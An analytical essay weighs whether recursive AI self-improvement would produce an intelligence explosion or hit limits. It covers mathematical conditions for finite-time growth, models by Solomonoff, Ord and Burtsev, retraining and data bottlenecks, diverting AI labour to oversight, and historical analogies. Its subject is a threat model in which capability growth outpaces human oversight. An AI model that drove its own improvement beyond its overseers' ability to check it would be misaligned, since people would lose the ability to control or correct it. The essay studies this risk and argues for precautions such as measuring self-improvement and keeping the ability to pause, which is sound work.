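For capability to become infinite, the rounds have to get shorter, and quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when both of these conditions hold:

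- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound

If the lengths of the rounds of improvement add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains from all the rounds add up to a finite amount, capability never passes a fixed ceiling, even after infinitely many rounds. If the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit, capability passes every level before a fixed date.

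Rounds of improvement may shrink towards zero length but do so too slowly for capability to become infinite in a finite time. Suppose they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. The total time grows without limit, so capability is still finite at every date, whatever finite amount each round adds. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total time is finite, and capability becomes infinite by the end of it even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

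Ord uses these two cases to show how sharp the threshold is, but they also show how little it can matter in practice. In the second case, the lengths of the rounds add up to about 100 years, and capability rises by only about 10 in the first ten years. In Ord's version of the first case, each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability starts at 1 and grows to a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years, yet it never reaches infinity.

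### An explosion with a speed limit

In one of the oldest models of an intelligence explosion, computing power per dollar doubles in less and less time. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that it was doubling every four years, and that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, which would shorten the doubling time again.

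Solomonoff expected 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain to cost $100 million by 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year on such machines, his equations reached infinity about 11 years later. He took this to mean that the equations would break down near that date, mainly because computing might stop getting cheaper. He still thought growth of at least 100-fold in those 11 years was very likely.

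Ord gives a simpler version, in which AI does all the research. Each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the next ones take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because it takes that long to make the new chips. The first four doublings take as long as before and end at year 3.75, and every later one takes three months. The table shows how much faster computers have become under this minimum and several others, counting only completed doublings.

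| Shortest possible doubling | By year 5 | By year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 year | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 256-fold |
| 3 months | 512-fold | 8,192-fold |
| 1 month | 262,144-fold | about 1 billion-fold |

With the three-month floor, computer speed no longer becomes infinite at year 4, but by year 6 computers are still about a thousand times faster than they would have been at the original pace. Solomonoff imagined a scientific community only 100 times as large as today's. He compared its effect on everyone else to receiving relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

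Adding a ceiling to the example still leaves room for rapid growth. With the three-month floor, computing speed reaches a ceiling of 100 times its starting level at about year 4.5, and would reach a ceiling of 1,000,000 times that level only about three years later, at about year 7.75. At the original pace, reaching these ceilings would take about 13 and 40 years.

### Four phases and six ceilings

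Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement can already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that controls how a model uses tools and divides up its work. But these rewrites change only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same. Better ways to train a model take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades.

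Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases, if each round improves AI by about the same percentage:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
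4. Capability approaches a ceiling and flattens.

In the example with the three-month floor, the rounds get shorter until year 3.5. The models that reach infinity describe only this second phase. They fail once the rounds stop getting shorter, which may happen long before AI comes near any ceiling.

Ord lists several possible ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict every chaotic system.
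- **Resources.** Our solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other design on the same computer.
- **Training data.** AI may lack information about skills that people rarely write down.
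- **The starting system.** Progress could stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that began it, or because AI systems become too large and complex to improve.

The first two ceilings are permanent but probably far too high to keep AI from becoming dangerous. The others could be low enough to do so, but they are also the ones researchers could most plausibly overcome, with a new kind of chip, a new design or new data.

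The distance to the ceiling also affects the speed of an explosion. It is one of three main factors in the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), along with the initial speed-up from automation and the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

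### The recursive criticality model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a single small improvement as it passes through the loop. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* measures how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of research, and χ is the share of this benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

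The formula for R does not include the time an improvement takes to speed up research, so a long delay cannot bring R below 1, but it does limit the speed of growth. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R during one delay. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect can at most double every six months.

Hardening, by contrast, can end the amplification. Burtsev simulated AI progress on a scale from 0, today's AI, to 1, a frontier, with research getting harder and harder as AI approaches the frontier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across important tasks, was at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The simulations with feedback all had a six-month delay and differed only in the strength of the feedback.

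| Strength of feedback (a) | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

At a feedback strength of 0.5, R stays below 1 throughout. AGI arrives less than three years earlier than it would without feedback, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier. The frontier is in the same place in every simulation, but at a strength of 15, hardening does not bring R below 1 until AI reaches about 0.87 on the scale, which is past superintelligence.

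The last row also shows that a delay may give little protection. The step from AGI to superintelligence takes 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay, so the speed of research during that step depends entirely on AI from before AGI. Even if AGI contributed nothing to research, superintelligence would arrive on the same date.

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, and nobody has measured how strong the feedback is or where the frontier lies. A new design could also move the frontier and push R above 1 again, so there could be several growth spurts.

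The model also shows how measuring the loop inside one company can be misleading. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations each have an R below 1 but share their improvements freely, and the group as a whole has an R above 1. The step from AGI to superintelligence takes 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in a scenario where laboratories keep most improvements to themselves, even though the open group puts in 20 percent less research effort.

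### What each damper would have to do

Different dampers are easier to compare when applied to the same model, in this case Ord's version of Solomonoff's. The second column gives the length of the first three doublings in years.

| Damper | First doublings | By year 6 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5 | infinite at year 4 | |
| Every doubling takes 50 percent longer | 3, 1.5, 0.75 | infinite at year 6 | |
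| Three months of retraining added to each | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75 | 256-fold | approaches one doubling every three months |
| Each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | 16-fold | infinite at year 8 |
| Each needs twice as much research as the last | 2, 2, 2 | 8-fold | one doubling every two years |
| Each needs three times as much research as the last | 2, 3, 4.5 | 4-fold | slower and slower |

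A fixed delay in each round of improvement stops capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't prevent an explosion. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for a model in which each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. If the delay is three months and each doubling of research yields about 1.4 doublings of software, capability stays finite, but the number of digits needed to write it down eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

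Retraining is the best-studied delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. A company can shorten this by using part of its progress to train an equally good model faster, instead of training a better one. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, with retraining it has to double six times. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

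Retraining causes a much longer delay if AI takes over research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In one simulation, it lengthened the explosion from 5 months to 16. Forethought's models still reach infinity because they let training times shrink towards zero, an assumption Ord doubts.

Longer rounds would prevent an explosion only if they stayed long despite every effort to shorten them and each brought only a modest gain. Testing might keep rounds long if more capable systems took longer and longer to check, though a company in a race could test less. Liu and colleagues name rising validation costs as a possible limit on self-improving AI, and point out that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation shorter.

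A limit that makes every step harder by the same factor delays an intelligence explosion but does not prevent it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the shortage of training data is such a limit. Companies can now improve their data by drawing on human experts, but AI that is better than the experts will have to create better examples itself. It will also invent techniques that no human has written about, and today's models need many examples to master a new idea. Both problems slow progress, but even if every step takes 50 percent longer, each one can still be shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

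A limit would only delay an intelligence explosion if it slowed research by about the same amount throughout, but it could prevent one if it grew until each doubling needed at least twice as much research as the last. Forethought concedes that a shortage of computing power might prevent an explosion, because algorithms might improve only half as fast on a fixed number of chips.

It would be hard to tell in advance which case we were in. By year 6, computers are 16 times faster if each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and 8 times faster if it needs twice as much. By year 8, the first process reaches infinity while the second is still doubling every two years. Ord therefore treats measured returns to AI research as limited evidence, because returns may change beyond the part of the curve measured so far. Close to the threshold, explosive growth could take many decades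 to show up in the economy, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

A limit would prevent dangerous growth only if it kept AI at a harmless level. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives conditions under which limits on energy and communication rule out infinite growth, but finite growth can still be dangerous. A shortage of chips and electricity could hold AI at a harmless level, but only until companies build more of both or need less. In Burtsev's simulations, such a shortage delays the deployment of AI but doesn't weaken the feedback that improves the software.

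People could also slow growth deliberately by moving AI systems from capability research to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues calculated that diverting a fixed share would only postpone the explosion. In their main example, the model reaches infinity after about 17 months, and diverting half of the AI workforce would delay this to about 44 months. Reducing the explosion to exponential growth would require diverting a rising share, from 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as today to 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable. A company would thus have to give up more of its fastest research as that research became more valuable.

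### What a delay would be worth

Preventing an explosion would not by itself keep progress slow. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but still finds one credible. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI does not speed up its own development.

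A delay has a larger effect if it applies to every round. In Solomonoff's model, with no minimum time per round, computers become 1,000 times faster just before year 4. If every round must take at least three months, they reach that speed 15 months later, and if every round must take at least a year, seven years later. A single six-month pause postpones it by only six months, after which growth continues at its old pace.

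Governments or companies could try to create such a floor. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. He also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds are approaching a natural floor. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that the rounds were still getting shorter.

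Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns that slowing down could postpone economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. But it would also give people more time to study each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Ord expects faster self-improvement to speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than the work of making them safe.

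More time helps only if safety work keeps up with capability. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows exponentially, without an explosion, and almost all AI labour gradually moves into oversight. Oversight still falls further behind, because the extra labour brings smaller returns there and each advance makes the next one much harder. They recommend measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder, as well as how much companies spend on it.

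## Whether the historical pattern carries over to AI

The table puts the same four questions to each case of self-feeding growth.

| Case | What fed the growth | What checked it, and who foresaw that | How far it had gone | Overcome later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | More people had more ideas and grew more food | Fewer births; demographers foresaw it, but the 1960 formula left it out | 3 billion people in 1960, 8.3 billion now | No |
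| Hanford reactor | Neutrons released more neutrons | Xenon; Wheeler foresaw the kind of problem but not its strength | Under 4 percent of planned power | Yes, within about four months |
| Hiroshima bomb | The same, without control rods | The core blew apart, as its designers expected | About 1 percent of the fuel, enough to destroy a city | No |
| Ebola, 2014 | Patients infected others | Isolation and safer burials, which the CDC had described | 28,000 cases, 11,000 deaths | No |
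| Clock speeds | Better chips paid for and helped design the next ones | Leakage and heat; Dennard foresaw it in 1974 | About 5,000-fold since 1971 | No, but parallel chips got around it |
| Solar power | Cheaper panels attracted more buyers | No lasting check yet, though forecasters kept expecting one | About 600 gigawatts installed in 2024 | |
| AI time horizon | More computing power and better training | No check yet, though a sigmoid fitted in early 2026 implied one at about four hours | About a working week | |

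A limit slowed or stopped growth in five of the seven cases. Hanford was the only case in which the limit surprised the people who best understood the process. This weakens the second step of the historical argument, that often nobody foresees the limit. The people who failed to foresee a limit had usually extended a curve without asking the specialists.

The fifth step, that the check comes before the danger, has weaker historical support. The bomb's limit came too late. Xenon delayed Hanford's plutonium production by months, and the end of rising clock speeds hardly slowed AI. Ebola is the only dangerous process in the table that stopped for good at an early stage, and it stopped because people worked to stop it. Growth in solar power and AI has not slowed when forecasters predicted it would.

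Seven cases can't settle the matter, but the argument from history also has more careful defenders than the simple version suggests.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects sustained acceleration. He disputes the strong claim that AI's general intelligence will grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Thorstad gives an example of faster growth, a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

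He gives five grounds for doubt, in this order:

1. Such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. Better hardware, for example, needs mines, factories and power plants, and it is implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.
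4. Matter and energy run short. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The last four grounds are better than an appeal to history alone because they identify what would slow growth. But they don't all support the same conclusion. Thorstad defines a bottleneck as an obstacle that hinders improvement until someone overcomes it. That describes a delay, but in his summary he treats one bottleneck as enough to halt an explosion. The fourth ground concerns limits on hardware, so it is much weaker against an explosion driven by better software on existing chips. The second leaves open how quickly research effort grows. A commenter on the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Thorstad's paper objects that AI could add research effort faster than the problems get harder, in which case progress would still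 accelerate.

The first ground depends on what counts as ordinary. The same comment cites evidence that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern. But the acceleration stopped around 1960, and no single hyperbola fits the population record before then, which weakens that reply.

In another exchange under the summary, a reader asked why an explosion would need to be "sustained" for more than a few days. The reply was that acceleration that soon fades produces something like the population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The comparison also supports the reader's doubt, because that growth transformed most of the planet's land.

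Thorstad is right that the strong claim needs strong evidence, but one can accept his low probability for it and still worry about a smaller explosion. He recognises that some arguments for catastrophe don't need machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than us, but he thinks their defenders have more to prove. Slower growth would give people time to react and rival projects time to compete. The defenders would also have to show that more ordinary abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, are enough to destroy or permanently disempower humanity.

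### What chess ratings can show

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, developed the fifth ground in January 2018, in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. The ratings of chess programs had risen in a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that the speed of improvement depended only on the logarithm of intelligence:

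dI/dt = c log I

Here I is the machine's intelligence and c is a constant. A machine at 1,000,000 on the scale would improve only six times as fast as a machine at 10. Growth would be barely faster than linear, with no explosion. Based on his study of computational complexity, the theory of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources, Felten found this very plausible but did not claim to know it.

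Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports an objection from some readers that a steady rise in chess ratings is really exponential progress. Toby Ord makes the same point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A program that gains 100 Elo points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each time, so its odds grow exponentially while its rating rises linearly.

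This changes Felten's conclusion more than one might expect. Suppose the output of machine design behaves like the odds of winning instead of the rating. His equation then turns into the general growth equation, dI/dt = kI^r, and r depends on how many points a program gains when its computing power doubles:

| Points gained per doubling | Odds of winning multiply by | r |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
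| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 120 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

All four rows would give a straight line on Felten's graph if computing power grew exponentially. The first two lead to a falling percentage growth rate, the third to exponential growth and the last to hyperbolic growth. Nobody knows whether odds or points are closer to what matters in designing machines, so we can't tell from the chess record which row applies.

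Chess also shows how much software can do. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on a desktop processor. Deep Rybka had about a fifth of the computing power and a rating some 500 points higher, which makes it roughly an 18 to 1 favourite. This shows that a shortage of chips need not stop progress in chess. It doesn't contradict Felten's graph, because he counted better algorithms among his inputs.

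The choice of scale causes the same problem for current AI. Progress looks linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index but steeply exponential on METR's time horizon. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, then, oddly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. The horizon had grown from nothing to just under five hours by Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 added about seven more.

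Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence-related performance that kept rising exponentially. METR published one the following year, called the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take people. But the shape of a trend depends on the measure used, so neither an exponential rise in time horizons nor a linear rise in chess ratings settles whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

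If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the condition for this kind of growth is the same on ordinary and logarithmic scales. But the infinity may be harmless. An AI system that stops making mistakes on some kind of task has an infinite average time between failures, though its success rate may only have risen from 99 to 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is a measure like this. It could go to infinity while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

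The length of each round of improvement is measured in months, so it also doesn't depend on how intelligence is scored. If AI completed successive rounds of equal difficulty in less and less time, the loop would be getting stronger on any scale of intelligence. Felten's argument is therefore still a reason to reject Good's word "unquestionably", because more intelligent machines might find the next improvement so much harder that they progressed no faster. But the argument isn't evidence that this will happen.

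### Choosing the cases

Critics who appeal to history draw on growth that has ended, because no one knows what will end growth until it ends. A process that is still growing never counts against their rule that runaway growth meets a limit, since its limit may lie ahead. The historical record also leaves out the worst possible cases. If the first nuclear test had set fire to the atmosphere, no one would have survived to record it as an exception.

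Yudkowsky gives a longer list in which growth takes many shapes. World economic output has grown roughly exponentially. American productivity growth fell from about 0.75 percent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 percent afterwards, even as scientists published more papers. In Europe, the number of new books grew faster than exponentially after the invention of printing. He warns against treating AI's growth as a random draw from these curves. Each shape had its own causes, so counting how often it occurs is little help in predicting a process with different causes.

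The forecast can also depend on which past cases AI is compared with. Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law, while an online commenter cited by Yudkowsky compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Forecasting from past cases works well for ordinary projects because they closely resemble earlier ones. Psychologists have found, for example, that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping better by remembering last year's than by planning this year's in detail. But uranium, viruses and chip factories have little in common except feedback, and AI that does research differs from all of them.

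The economist Robin Hanson reads history in nearly the opposite way from the critics. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson describes long periods of steady growth, broken by rare jumps to a faster rate:

| New growth mode | Began about |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago |
| Humans | 2 million years ago |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago |
| Industry | 200 years ago |

The new modes arrived "with little warning", and Hanson judged from their spacing that another might already be due. He expected the transition to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month, compared with about every 15 years now. Four events are far too few to support such estimates, and Yudkowsky thinks Hanson claims to know too much. The sequence still matters for the argument because its surprises are accelerations. It also includes growth that changed the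 world long before anything slowed it. Humans wiped out many large animals when there were only a few million of us, and industry began to warm the climate before most of its growth had happened.

Smaller accelerations have also surprised experts, and if unforeseen limits count as evidence about AI, these should too. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was two and a half times as powerful as predicted, graphics chips made for video games turned out to suit neural networks, and AI progress sped up in 2024.

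Yudkowsky goes further and argues that unknown possibilities should, on balance, favour an intelligent system, because it will look for the good ones and leave the bad ones alone. A contract that costs a penny and could lose a quadrillion dollars does no harm to someone who knows not to sign it. This is convincing for opportunities but not for obstacles, such as the xenon at Hanford, which the engineers could not choose to avoid.

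He also sees a problem with his own argument. If unknown possibilities can justify any forecast of AI's power, no evidence could count against the forecast. Appealing to an unidentified limit on growth has the same problem, because a critic can always say that the limit has yet to appear.

### When the researcher improves too

Yudkowsky sets history aside mainly because past growth never improved the minds that produced it. Farming, printing, science and computers gave people better tools, but their brains kept essentially the same design, and nobody could use the profits from an invention to make their neurons faster. An AI system, or a company building one, could put its gains into larger models, faster processors and better learning algorithms.

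Yudkowsky supports this with a lesson from economics. For years, inflation and unemployment had moved in opposite directions, so governments hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. When they tried, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship broke down. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that a past pattern is a poor guide once people change the conditions that produced it. Yudkowsky sees Moore's law as such a pattern, because it describes how fast chips improved while the engineers' own thinking speed stayed constant.

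Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so Yudkowsky considers a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours physically possible. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asks whether such minds would still need 18 months to design the next generation of chips. They would presumably need less, but the millionfold speedup applies only to thinking that doesn't depend on the outside world, and they would still have to wait for factories and experiments.

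Human evolution provides evidence that better minds are feasible. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. This counts against the idea that every small gain in intelligence requires a vast increase in hardware. But the evidence comes from a single lineage, and the improvements came from natural selection rather than from *Homo erectus* designing its successors. It is therefore much better evidence about how hard it is to improve a mind than about whether a mind can keep improving itself.

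The difference Yudkowsky identifies is real, and it weakens any direct inference from neutrons or viruses, which don't become more skilful as they multiply. But even if the old limits don't apply to AI, new ones might. The closest precedent is chip design, where computers made engineers more productive, yet the industry still needed 18 times as many researchers to maintain the pace of progress. Those computers could not replace the engineers, though, and AI research is now testing what happens when computers can.

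### Chalmers and the defeaters

Chalmers breaks the case for an explosion into steps so that a critic has to say which one is wrong. He argues that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this will lead to superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents it.

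The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one generation is 10 percent better than its creator, it can build a successor that is 10 percent better again. Chalmers doesn't need intelligence to be a single thing, because his argument would also work with programming ability, provided that better programmers can create still better ones and that other important abilities rise along with programming ability.

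He sorts the ways this could fail into three kinds:

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or may face diminishing returns after the first few steps.
- **Correlation obstacles.** AI may become ever better at programming without becoming much better at science, war or anything else that matters.
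- **Defeaters.** AI or people may have the ability to build a more intelligent successor but not use it. A disaster or a lack of resources could prevent them, or they could choose not to, or someone could stop them.

Chalmers deliberately defines "defeater" narrowly. If the term covered anything that might prevent an explosion, he would be claiming only that an explosion will happen unless it doesn't. To answer him, a critic must therefore say which kind of obstacle will turn up, not just that something will.

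Chalmers acknowledged that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expected energy supplies to last for many generations of AI. He thought deliberate choice was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block the technology, because a foreign power might then get it first.

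Thorstad disputes the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers had supported by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design computers, so greater intelligence may not always bring greater design ability. And it isn't obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

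If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to get there. The table shows what happens if the gain shrinks with each generation instead.

| Each gain, compared with the last | Final level |
|---|---|
| The same size | No limit |
| 98 percent as large | About 130 times the start |
| 95 percent as large | About 7 times the start |
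| Half as large | About 1.2 times the start |

One example from the 1930s and 1940s isn't enough to determine which row is right, so Thorstad's criticism succeeds. But his own position holds only if the gains shrink quickly enough, and evidence from drugs, crops and chips can't establish that to within three percentage points either. Chalmers can also fall back on the argument that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

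### Planning for a limit nobody has named

There is some chance that an unforeseen limit would slow or stop an intelligence explosion. Fermi and Wheeler understood neutrons far better than anyone understands intelligence, and xenon still stopped their reactor once it ran at high power. AI systems doing research on a scale nobody has tried could run into a similar limit, and no existing model of an intelligence explosion would include it.

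The chance that such a limit would act before AI becomes dangerous depends partly on how much growth physics allows. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 100 times its present capability on some scale, and physics allows 10 billion times. If the unknown limit is equally likely to lie in any of the ten tenfold steps up to that maximum, the chance that it comes before the danger is 20 percent. If physics allows only 10,000 times, there are four steps and the chance is 50 percent. The cases of population, Ebola and nuclear fission give no reason to prefer either assumption. Alexander's Lindy rule doesn't help either, because it estimates how long a trend will last and not the level it will reach.

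There is some reason to doubt that the limit lies just above human ability. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible intelligence, and the slowness of nerve signals suggests that intelligence well beyond ours is possible. A limit could still fall near the human level if it came from AI's dependence on people, for example because AI had only human work to learn from. But researchers have already identified that possible limit and can test how strong it is.

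Planners also need to consider what happens if the hoped-for limit doesn't come. If a precaution would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 1 percent as much as the catastrophe, it is worth paying for unless the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. A planner who wanted to skip it on the grounds that growth always meets a limit would have to be more than 98 percent confident that the limit would come early enough to prevent the catastrophe, and the historical record comes nowhere near supporting that much confidence.

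Thorstad raises a fair objection to acting early. If the danger is far off, precautions designed now may not fit the technology that exists by then, and later generations will know more and have more money. The objection is weaker now that AI contributes more to AI research. It also applies less to precautions that are useful whether or not the danger is far off, such as measuring how fast AI improves itself and keeping the ability to pause.

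DuPont's engineers faced the same kind of uncertainty. Before anyone knew about the xenon, they gave the Hanford reactor spare fuel channels in case the reaction was weaker than expected, and extra control rods in case it was stronger.
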